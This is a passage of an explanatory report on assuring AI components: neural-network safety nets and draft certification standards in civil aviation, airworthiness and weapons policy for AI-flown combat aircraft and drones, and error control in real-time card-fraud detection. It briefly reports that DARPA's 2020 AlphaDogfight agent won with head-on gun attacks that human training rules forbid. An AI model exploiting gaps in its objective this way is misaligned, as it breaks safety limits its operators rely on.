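To build a safety net, designers compare the network with the table at every entry, rather than proving selected properties, and store the entries that the network gets wrong. In operation, the computer checks this list of exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. If the table had a million entries and the network were right on 97% of them, the list would have 30,000 entries.

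*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center, tested many network designs on simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each and reproduced at least 97% of the table entries. With the exceptions included, the horizontal system shrank by almost three orders of magnitude and the vertical one by more than one, and both matched their tables at every entry.

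This guarantee covers only the points in the table. If the table has entries for distances of 1,000 m and 1,100 m, the comparison doesn't test the network at 1,050 m. An earlier study used a solver to check 304,000 whole regions between the points, but only with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The full state spaces of the real systems are up to 10,000 times larger than those in the 2026 work. A network that matches the table perfectly will also reproduce any mistake in it on the aircraft. The method won't work for the landing aid, because nobody has a table with the right answer for every possible image.

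### The draft industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE's joint committee has been developing a standard for learning assurance, ARP6983 / ED-324. Its basic unit is the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. In the landing aid, the constituent would include the network and the software that crops and scales the image for it. The camera and the display would remain outside it, under existing standards. This boundary prevents a team from submitting an excellent network while neglecting the code that feeds it. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the team must check that the installed version matches the trained one after the parts are integrated, because no test of a single software or hardware item can establish this.

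The draft's first issue covers only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and only if developers train and freeze them before use. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and leaves information security and human factors to other documents.

Developers must still begin with a conventional hazard assessment, and they can't use the draft standard if that assessment assigns the constituent a level above C. A landing aid that only displays guidance in clear daylight might qualify. If the same network steered the autopilot in fog, a wrong runway position could destroy the aircraft, so developers couldn't use the draft standard to get it approved.

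The committee's slides describe a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Since everyone expects the model to make some errors, this distinction makes sense only if the requirements state how many errors, and how large, are acceptable. The draft does treat safety largely as performance against thresholds, so those thresholds need as much scrutiny as the network.

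The standard is late. A first ballot at SAE International ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In its annual report that month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the document as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. No final text appears to exist yet, so the level C ceiling and the restriction to frozen supervised models are still draft provisions. Supporting papers on use cases and reinforcement learning have a target date of June 2027.

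### What EASA and the FAA expect

EASA is writing rules before the standard is ready. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act, which applies across many sectors. The specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. They are still proposals, so applicants can't yet rely on them as law.

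The specifications are generic. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal, due in 2026, would incorporate them into the rules for each branch of aviation. The second proposal may not have been published. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent publications but not a second.

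The list did include Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge, and Level 3, advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent. The proposal goes well beyond draft ED-324, but it explores how to assure such systems and doesn't approve any. Issue 2 had already limited unsupervised learning, which works without labels, to level D at first, partly because its errors are harder to bound.

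Until the rules exist, EASA sets conditions for individual projects based on the concept paper. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of the year. They also reported that EASA was worried ED-324 might arrive too late to support the rules.

The FAA began with individual applications and has left general rules for later. Under its 2024 roadmap, it keeps existing certification processes wherever they work and settles new questions through issue papers, which record what a particular applicant must show. For the cruising-altitude adviser described earlier, Collins Aerospace submitted an account of the network and its domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then agreed a method of compliance in an approved issue paper. It did not treat the network's small part in a larger system as a reason to relax the usual assurance requirements.

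The FAA also has a reservation about ED-324, which is that it concentrates on the development process at the expense of the finished model. In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate:

- precision: how closely the outputs agree with the expected ones in the data
- behaviour, both inside the operational domain and outside it
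- expected error when the model makes predictions
- confidence in the output, as a statistical measure
- sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes
- completeness of the data across the valid inputs

This account also dates from 2025, and the FAA may have refined its expectations since.

The disagreement resembles the older one over DO-178C, in which critics objected that good practice doesn't guarantee a reliable result. The FAA's reservation is reasonable, because a team could complete every record in the table of steps and still produce a poor network. But measurements of the finished model depend on the quality of the data, and the model would score well on precision and expected error despite the mislabelled runway. Only a check of how people made the labels would be likely to expose the mistake. A company that wants to sell the landing aid in both Europe and the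 United States should therefore expect to supply both kinds of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without an agreed standard, it may have to do much of the certification work twice.

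## How are combat aircraft with AI cleared to fly?

Armed services clear their own aircraft, so they can accept a risk that EASA or the FAA would refuse, if a sufficiently senior official signs for it. An AI pilot can therefore fly before the civil standards for learned components are finished. A successful flight reveals little about the evidence behind the approval, because the authority may have relied mainly on the safety pilot in the cockpit.

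### Who approves a military aircraft

In the United States, each service has its own airworthiness authority. Its engineers start from MIL-HDBK-516C, a 2014 Department of Defense handbook that lists criteria for structures, engines, software and everything else that keeps an aircraft safe in flight. Each criterion has a standard to meet and a way of showing compliance, such as analysis or flight test. The programme and the authority tailor the list by removing criteria that don't apply, such as those for ejection seats on an uncrewed aircraft, and adding any that are missing. They use the tailored list as the basis for certification.

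The handbook's software chapter calls for engineers to trace each safety-critical function through every processor and program that supports it. An AI pilot that manoeuvres near the ground is one of those programs. But the handbook predates learned flight software and has no criteria written for it, so the programme and the authority must work out their own.

When an aircraft does not meet a criterion, engineers assess the resulting risk and an official decides whether to accept it. A test aircraft can also fly on a limited release that restricts it to certain heights, speeds and places. Clearing an AI agent to fly at 20,000 feet over a desert range, with a pilot aboard, takes far less evidence than clearing the same agent to fly low over a town.

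In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority, set up after a Nimrod aircraft was lost in 2006, regulates military flying. Defence Standard 00-056 requires suppliers to deliver a safety case, an assurance case arguing that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The standard sets objectives and leaves most of the methods to the supplier. This allows for new technology, but the supplier and the Ministry of Defence still have to agree on how much evidence about a learned component is enough. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 policy on dependable AI, adds duties such as assessing ethical risks and naming senior officers responsible for AI, but it doesn't replace airworthiness approval.

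### Classifying one AI manoeuvre

MIL-STD-882E is the US military's system safety standard, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes it the basis for safety work on autonomous weapons. The standard assesses most hazards by combining severity with probability. The probability of a software failure is very hard to determine, so for software the standard replaces probability with the degree of control the software has.

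Suppose the AI pilot sets the bank angle and load in a hard turn at low level to escape a missile. The classification takes five steps:

1. Identify the hazard. At 5 g, a bank of about 78 degrees keeps the turn level. If the AI pilot banks to 85 degrees instead, the wings no longer support the aircraft's full weight, and from 100 m it reaches the ground in about six seconds.
2. Judge the severity. A crash could kill the pilot or people below, which makes it catastrophic. An uncrewed aircraft over an empty range doesn't escape this category if it costs $10 million or more, because the standard counts financial loss as well as deaths.
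3. Choose the software control category, which depends on whether anything independent can intervene in time.
4. Read the software criticality index from the matrix below.
5. Carry out the level of rigour, meaning the analysis and testing, that the index demands.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no independent safeguard can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
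| 2: an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: someone or something else must complete the command, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4: the software only informs a decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5: no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the AI pilot commands the controls directly, it falls into category 1 and receives index 1. Adding an independent ground-collision monitor moves it to category 2, but the index stays at 1 because the hazard is catastrophic. This is stricter than the common civil allocation that Fenn and colleagues describe, in which a level A monitor allows the complex function to be level C. Category 3 would lower the index to 2, but nobody has time to confirm each command in a missile engagement.

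Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Code analysis is hard to apply to a neural network, because reading the network's code doesn't reveal the heights at which it banks the aircraft too steeply.

The standard doesn't ban an AI pilot if the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, but the team must record the software's contribution to system risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the high risk.

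A safety pilot may also count as the independent safeguard in category 2 if the aircraft is high enough. At 20,000 feet, the pilot has time to notice the excessive bank and take over, but at 100 m there are at most six seconds to do so, and less if the aircraft is to have room to recover.

Designers can instead have the AI pilot request a left turn, for example, while conventional software calculates the bank and load and blocks any combination that would lose height near the ground. The steep-bank hazard then arises mainly in software that engineers can analyse line by line.

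### Separating flight-critical and mission software

This division of work is the basis of many modern combat aircraft. Flight-critical software keeps the aircraft stable and within its structural limits. Mission software handles the radar, displays, weapons and tactics, and it is where designers normally want to put the AI pilot. The two may run on separate computers. If they share one, the operating system must keep them apart in memory and time, for example like this:

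```
one 20-millisecond cycle
 0–8 ms    flight-critical software reads sensors and moves the controls
 8–18 ms   mission software runs, including the AI pilot
18–20 ms   reserve
```

If the AI pilot gets stuck in an endless loop, the operating system stops it at 18 milliseconds and the flight-critical software runs on time in the next cycle. The mission software can write only to its own memory and to a small message area, where it leaves requests such as "turn left at 4 g". The flight-critical software checks each request against fixed limits before acting on it.

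The partition lets mission software change faster because most of the evidence about the flight-critical software remains valid. Suppose a team retrains the AI pilot to counter a new missile. If the messages, timing and limits stay the same, the team has to test the new AI pilot and the interface, but it doesn't have to repeat the work on the control laws. If the new tactic needs 7 g and the limit is 5 g, the flight-critical software has to change too, and the older, slower process applies.

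The partition must meet the strictest requirements, because a leak would undermine everything that depends on it. It also blocks only commands that exceed the defined limits. For example, a 4 g turn may be within the aircraft's structural limits and still cause a collision with a wingman.

These obligations still apply when AI writes the code. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified input and require a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

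The partition made it possible to fly Sweden's Gripen E fighter with an AI agent. Its manufacturer, Saab, and the German company Helsing flew it with Helsing's agent Centaur three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range, where opponents fight with radar and long-range missiles, and signalled to the pilot when to fire. In the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. A pilot was aboard throughout and could take back control.

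Saab credits the quick integration to the aircraft's separation of flight-critical and mission software. The flights support that claim, since Centaur flew on a fighter already in production instead of a purpose-built research aircraft. They are much weaker evidence about Centaur's tactics, because three flights cover few situations and the published account comes from the two companies that hope to sell the result.

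### One interface for two combat drones

The US Air Force also applies the partition to procurement. Its collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) are drones meant to accompany crewed fighters. The first two are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The Air Force buys their mission software separately from the aircraft and connects it through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of government-owned interface standards. Any supplier can write software to these standards, so the Air Force doesn't depend on the aircraft's manufacturer for each upgrade.

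In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it had integrated outside suppliers' software into both the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A. Air Force Times reported that the YFQ-42A flew with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software and accurately followed commands that an operator on the ground sent for more than four hours. It was less clear whether the YFQ-44A had flown with outside software. *Air Force Integrates A-GRA Across Multiple CCA Platforms* (Edwards, 2026) reported that flight testing had begun on both types, but Anduril told Air Force Times that it still looked forward to flying with Shield AI's software, Hivemind. According to Halldale's *Air Force Awards Contract for Autonomous Aircraft Software*, Hivemind was flying on the YFQ-44A by July, when Shield AI also won a production contract.

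These flights are good evidence that the software is portable, because the aircraft exchanged messages with it correctly and carried out its commands. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the programme, went further and said the Air Force could rapidly deploy the best algorithms on any compliant aircraft. That may be true of installing them, but the tactics must be shown to be safe for each combination of software and aircraft.

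Suppose the same software commands a U-turn on two imaginary drones, each flying level at 250 m/s:

| | Drone that can turn at 6 g | Drone that can turn at 3 g |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of turn | 1,080 m | 2,250 m |
| Time to reverse direction | 13.5 s | 28 s |

Both drones accept the command and execute it as well as they can, so both pass the interface test. But if a mountain were 1,500 m ahead, the first drone would turn in time and the second would hit it. The interface could report each aircraft's turning limit, but someone would still have to show that the software uses that limit correctly. A common interface also doesn't show whether the software identifies the right target or copes with jamming.

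### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The best-known evidence about AI tactics comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The agent that won its simulated AlphaDogfight contest in 2020 had perfect information about its opponent's position and relied on head-on gun attacks. Training rules, which let pilots practise combat safely by setting limits such as a minimum height and a minimum distance between aircraft, forbid these attacks because they risk a collision. The agent had no reason to follow the rules that its human opponent had followed throughout their career.

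DARPA and the Air Force then moved to the X-62A, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues later tested Guardrails. In December 2022, AI agents flew it for more than 17 hours. The opponents and weapons were simulated, so there was no danger of a collision while engineers compared the aircraft's behaviour with the simulator's. They found differences but considered none of them major.

By September 2023, the X-62A was flying against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

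DARPA counted more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. This pace shows how quickly a research team can correct an agent, but it also weakens the flights as a test record because different flights tested different software. Even if all 21 flights had used one version and no safety pilot had intervened, they would support only the claim that interventions occur in fewer than about 13% of flights.

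The public evidence from 2022 and 2023 shows that AI agents could fly a real fighter in close combat under supervision. Because DARPA did not say who won the dogfights, the evidence doesn't show that the agents fought better than human pilots. It also doesn't show how they would behave with no safety pilot aboard.

### VENOM and DARPA's next programme

The X-62A is a unique research aircraft, but the Air Force and DARPA have since converted a group of ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent had flown one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can change between human and AI control with a switch. The conversion automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software.

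This differs from the X-62A tests, which involved changing thousands of lines of code. If the core software is unchanged, the evidence about it from decades of F-16 flying should still be useful. The switch and the connection to the flight controls are new, so they need the closest attention. The switch would be a poor safeguard if it stopped working when the AI's computer failed.

*AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) describes simulation and ground tests going back to 2024, followed by airworthiness flights in June 2026 and AI control only in July. Testing the modified aircraft before the AI flies it makes it easier to tell whether a later problem comes from the conversion or from the AI.

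DARPA will now use VENOM aircraft in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which concerns multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as now routine for AI. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reports that the tests will progress from single aircraft to groups.

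Long-range combat gives a safety pilot more time to prevent a collision, but it makes the agent's tactics harder to judge. In a dogfight, everyone can see where the opponent is, whereas at 80 km the agent works from incomplete and possibly false sensor data. At that range, a poor decision may have no visible effect until a missile arrives minutes later. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed AIR until July, acknowledged that many hard questions remain about how well combat AI performs in such conditions and how far it can be trusted.

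### Testing drones with the people who will use them

A combat drone has no safety pilot, so tests need another way to limit the harm when something goes wrong. For missiles, a person on the ground traditionally sends a destruct command. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a US Navy test of an automatic unit that replaces this person. The unit compares its GPS position with stored boundaries and issues the destruct command if the missile crosses one or loses GPS for too long.

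The Navy team installed the unit on a crewed NASA aircraft in September 2025 and deliberately flew across the boundaries. The unit issued the right commands after each crossing and after a simulated loss of GPS, and the test cost less than half as much as similar conventional tests. One flight can't establish a failure rate, but it tested the logic in the air without risking a missile. The approach has a limit for combat drones, because if the unit destroys the aircraft whenever it loses GPS, an enemy could bring the drone down with a jammer.

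The Air Force has begun to test its drones outside the usual flight-test programme. In July 2026, its Experimental Operations Unit repeatedly flew the YFQ-44A alongside crewed aircraft from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that crews also practised refuelling the drones, loading inert missiles and launching again. The Air Force's independent operational test centre observed under a new rapid process. The centre's commander said that such exercises can supply data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process," according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

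In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical orders, and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres. This was a harder test of autonomy than the four hours of direct commands in February. The Air Force also sent two drones of each type to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first exercise as part of a large force, as UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* reports.

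ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that Anduril and General Atomics had already received production contracts in June. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. Ordering aircraft before these tests is less risky if the partition works, because the Air Force can replace the mission software later. A fault in the airframe, the flight-critical software or the interface would be much more expensive to correct across a fleet.

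### The directive on autonomous weapons

Airworthiness approval covers whether an aircraft can fly safely. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, covers the risk that it attacks something its commanders didn't intend. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

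The distinction depends on the order as much as on the aircraft:

| Order | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the two enemy aircraft that the F-22 pilot has picked out | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any enemy fighter of a certain type in this area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Under supervision, shoot down missiles attacking a crewed ship | Autonomous, but defensive | No |

The second order needs review because a type of aircraft doesn't count as a specific group of targets. A drone designed to carry out both the first and second orders needs the review even if operators mostly use the first. An AI pilot that only manoeuvres the aircraft while a human selects the targets may not need the review. The directive doesn't cover unarmed aircraft.

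If a system needs review, senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff make the first decision. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the system can end an engagement or ask for human input when it can't stay within the intended time and area. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process in cases of urgent military need.

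The testing requirements apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well:

- Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts.
- They must analyse unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole.
- For systems with AI, they must confirm that they can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.
- After initial operational testing, they must check that changes haven't degraded critical safety features.
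- The service that owns the system must monitor it for changes in design or environment that call for more tests.

The directive doesn't specify how many tests are enough. It requires "sufficient confidence" and makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission. The mission condition prevents a weapon from meeting the definition simply by never firing.

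The text dates from January 2023 and may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to warn of the risks of a rapid update and ask how the Pentagon would limit them if it shortened testing. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to have been published.

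### Evidence that is not public

DARPA has not released the results of the X-62A dogfights. According to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or simulated combat tasks the YFQ-44A performed for the F-22 pilot, or any details of the software. No hazard analysis, software classification or airworthiness basis for either drone appears to be public.

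DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon under Directive 3000.09. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a given drone has passed the review, received a waiver or never needed one. The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a passage in which AI would initiate actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

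Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew when an AI pilot breaks off an attack could exploit that knowledge. There is less reason to withhold figures such as the number of safety-pilot takeovers, training-rule violations, or flights per software version. These would help outsiders judge how safe the flying is and would reveal little about tactics.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the findings. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects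 were at an early stage, but the directive requires a monitoring regime before any weapon that needs senior review can be fielded. The office that helps teach the principles across the department had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and GAO reported that the office was unlikely to fill the rest.

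## How is a real-time fraud detection system built to limit its errors?

A bank that handles ten million card payments a day has more data about its fraud model than anyone could inspect, but much of it is late or biased. The bank therefore needs safeguards against wrong decisions and a way to find out how often it makes them.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a customer orders headphones online for €100. The shop's payment processor and the card network may each assess the risk before the request reaches the bank's decision engine, which might handle it like this:

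1. Basic checks: the engine confirms that the card is active, that the customer has enough money or credit, and that the payment is within the card's limits.
2. Blocking rules: simple if-then rules decline payments that are almost certainly fraudulent.
3. Features: the engine gathers the fraud model's inputs, such as the amount, the shop, the customer's average spending and the place of the last purchase.
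4. Learned score: the model turns the features into an estimated probability of fraud, here 2%.
5. Action: the engine compares the score with its thresholds, then approves, declines or asks for proof of identity. It may also send an approved payment to an analyst for review.

Analysts review transactions afterwards because they can't investigate while the customer waits. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) puts the usual delay at a few minutes to several days. An analyst who confirms a fraud blocks the card, which prevents further losses but may not recover the first one.

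Some systems do not use the learned model to approve or block payments in real time. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues) describes one, based on an industrial partner's system, in which only basic checks and blocking rules can stop a payment. The model then ranks the authorised payments and sends the riskiest to investigators, who phone the cardholders. A false alarm leads to a phone call instead of a refused purchase, but the first fraudulent payment on a card goes through unless the checks or rules stop it. The neural network that recommends cruising altitudes has a similarly limited role.

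A model that scores payments before approval has very little time. Stripe's *How we built it* says that this payment processor assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds. Mastercard (2024) gives less than 50 milliseconds for its newer scoring technology, while an infographic from Mastercard promises decisions in under 125. Each figure covers only one company's share of the journey. A bank that allowed itself 100 milliseconds might divide them like this:

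```
 0–10 ms    basic checks and blocking rules
10–35 ms    collect the features
35–75 ms    learned score
75–85 ms    choose the action, using simpler rules if no score has arrived
85–100 ms   reserve
```

Some features summarise months of spending and take time to calculate, so systems often calculate them in advance for each cardholder. The results can be out of date. If the bank updates them overnight and a thief makes ten purchases in an hour, the model's inputs won't reflect the sudden activity unless a separate, faster counter records it.

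### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and C the cost of a false decline:

```
expected cost of approving = p × L
expected cost of declining = (1 − p) × C

decline when   p × L > (1 − p) × C
which means    p > C / (C + L)
```

If C is €5 and L is €100, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%, so the bank should approve the headphone purchase. The threshold falls as the amount rises. With C still at €5, it would be 20% for a €20 purchase and about 0.5% for a €1,000 one. A single threshold for all payments would therefore be too strict with small purchases or too lenient with large ones.

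A third option is to ask for proof of identity. Online shops often do this through 3-D Secure (3DS), a protocol that lets the bank check the customer's identity, for example with a code or its app. Suppose the check stops 90% of frauds but makes 10% of legitimate customers give up. It then costs an average of €0.50 per legitimate payment and leaves an expected loss of €10 per fraud.

| Probability of fraud | Approve | Ask for proof | Decline | Cheapest |
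|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €0.10 | €0.51 | €5.00 | Approve |
| 2% | €2.00 | €0.69 | €4.90 | Ask |
| 10% | €10.00 | €1.45 | €4.50 | Ask |
| 50% | €50.00 | €5.25 | €2.50 | Decline |

The bank should now approve below about 0.55%, decline above 31% and ask in between. The extra option raises the threshold for declining from 4.8% to 31%, which spares many legitimate customers a refusal. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* describes a similar method that estimates the expected profit from each available response. The answer depends on the customer's bank, because many US banks have low completion rates for 3DS. If half the legitimate customers gave up, asking about the headphones would cost €2.65, more than simply approving them. (Regulations also require authentication for some payments, whatever the calculation shows.)

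This method works only if 2% of the payments that score 2% are fraudulent, and many training methods distort the scores. Because fraud is so rare, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained their models on balanced samples, keeping all the frauds and removing most of the legitimate payments. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a score of 50% from such a model corresponds to a true probability of only 0.1%. A payment would need a score of about 98% for its true probability to reach the 4.8% threshold. The distortion does no harm in a system that only ranks payments for investigators, but a system that applied the cost formula to the raw scores would treat far too many legitimate payments as fraud.

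### Why most flagged payments are legitimate

Suppose 0.1% of the bank's ten million daily payments are fraudulent. The engine flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the legitimate ones, and declines every payment it flags.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 8,000 | 49,950 | 57,950 |
| Approved | 2,000 | 9,940,050 | 9,942,050 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

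Only 13.8% of the declined payments are fraudulent. This share is the engine's precision, and the 80% of frauds it catches is its recall. Precision is low because legitimate payments outnumber frauds by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them can produce more declines than there are frauds. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the engine could wrongly decline only 0.08% of legitimate payments.

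Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging the engine. The engine decides 99.5% of payments correctly, but approving every payment would be correct 99.9% of the time and would stop no fraud.

The engine can be a good investment despite its low precision. At the costs above, it prevents €800,000 of fraud a day and causes €250,000 of harm through false declines. But the break-even cost of a false decline is about €16, and C is difficult to measure. If one wrongly refused customer in a hundred closed an account worth €1,500, C would rise from €5 to €20 and the declines would cost €1 million a day. A bank that counts only the lost fee on the refused purchase will decline too many people.

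### Safeguards around the score

Hard rules limit the harm a wrong score can do. Some cap the amount of a payment, and others cap the number of payments. The second kind helps against card testing, in which fraudsters make many small payments to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Stripe introduced dozens of rate limiters, which cap the number of requests its system will process in a short period, and reported that they had blocked nearly 40 million card-testing payments in less than a year. A rate limiter doesn't have to judge whether a payment is fraudulent, so engineers can verify it much more easily than a fraud model.

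Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems* describes a platform that evaluates thousands of business rules in tens of milliseconds and runs several models in parallel. One of its products, Safety Net, is meant to prevent catastrophic fraud. Each rule may be easy to read, but the interactions among thousands of them are hard to predict, so a rule set this large is not a simple safety monitor of the kind used in aircraft.

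Hard rules mainly limit fraud losses. False declines need a different safeguard, because no simple test can show that a single decline was wrong. A monitor can instead track the overall decline rate. The bank in the example processes about 7,000 payments in an average minute and declines about 40 of them. If a faulty update raised the decline rate to 5%, the engine would decline about 350 a minute, far outside normal variation. The monitor could then restore the previous model or alert an engineer. Restoring it automatically is risky, since a real attack would also increase the number of declines.

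When the score doesn't arrive in time, the engine falls back on its reserve rules or a simpler model. If 0.1% of 10 million daily payments time out, this fallback decides 10,000 cases a day. It should need fewer data sources than the main model, because a failed customer database could otherwise disable both. Timeouts also tend to coincide with heavy traffic, so testing the fallback in light traffic is a poor guide to how it will perform on the busiest shopping day of the year.

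If the fallback fails too, the bank can approve or decline payments by default. Without a score, the best estimate of an ordinary payment's fraud risk is the overall fraud rate of 0.1%. Approving a €100 payment then has an expected cost of €0.10, while declining it costs about €5. Approval is cheaper until the fraud rate reaches 4.8%, or 48 times the normal level. Fraudsters who notice the outage could push the rate that high, so the bank might approve only payments up to €50 and no more than three per card. A thief with 1,000 stolen cards could then take at most €150,000.

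When the bank's whole engine is unreachable, the card network decides on its behalf, which is called stand-in processing. According to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, the banks set the parameters for these decisions themselves. Visa's *Smarter STIP* says that banks' fixed rules tend to be too cautious and approve only 67% of payments, compared with 93% when the banks are available. In February 2019, a Canadian processor was down for eight hours and all 600,000 payments were declined. At the usual 93% approval rate, about 558,000 would have gone through.

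In October 2020, Visa introduced a fallback model trained to imitate each bank's past decisions. It runs on Visa's systems, so it can keep working when the bank's computers fail. Visa reports that the model's decisions match the banks' in over 95% of cases, and that in six months of testing its approval rate stayed within 1% of theirs on average. However, approving every transaction would match the banks' decisions about 93% of the time, so the first figure is less impressive than it looks. Similar approval rates can also hide errors, because wrong approvals and wrong refusals cancel out.

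Visa's model has 2.9 million parameters, so it also breaks the aviation rule that the recovery function should be simpler than the function it replaces. This is easier to accept for payments, where most mistakes are reversible and the simple rules have a poor record. A model that imitates a bank protects against outages, but it will also reproduce the bank's mistakes.

### Why payment data mislead evaluators

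To fill in the table of ten million payments, someone must know which ones were fraudulent. Online shops commonly rely on chargebacks to find out, according to *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018). A chargeback returns money to the cardholder, who must first notice the payment and dispute it with the bank.

The delay makes a new model look better than it is. Suppose that two weeks after a day's payments, customers have disputed only 800 of the 2,000 frauds that the engine missed. Even if the bank knew about all 8,000 frauds that the engine stopped, recall would appear to be 8,000 out of 8,800, or 91%, instead of 80%. Some errors never disappear, because after a certain period banks treat every undisputed payment as legitimate, including frauds that nobody noticed.

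The missing outcomes of declined payments also affect the next model. Michael Manapat, then an engineer at Stripe, gave an example in a 2018 talk (*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*). A team puts a fraud model into service and trains a replacement a year later by the same method. The replacement performs much worse, both in validation and in use. Manapat mainly blames the first model, which had been blocking the obvious frauds and so removed them from the new training data. The replacement may therefore never learn to recognise those frauds, and may let them through. Fraudsters may also have adapted.

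Cases that analysts have reviewed are more recent and carefully labelled, but they are cases the model flagged as suspicious. If the model misses a new kind of fraud, analysts rarely see examples of it, so the next version has few to learn from.

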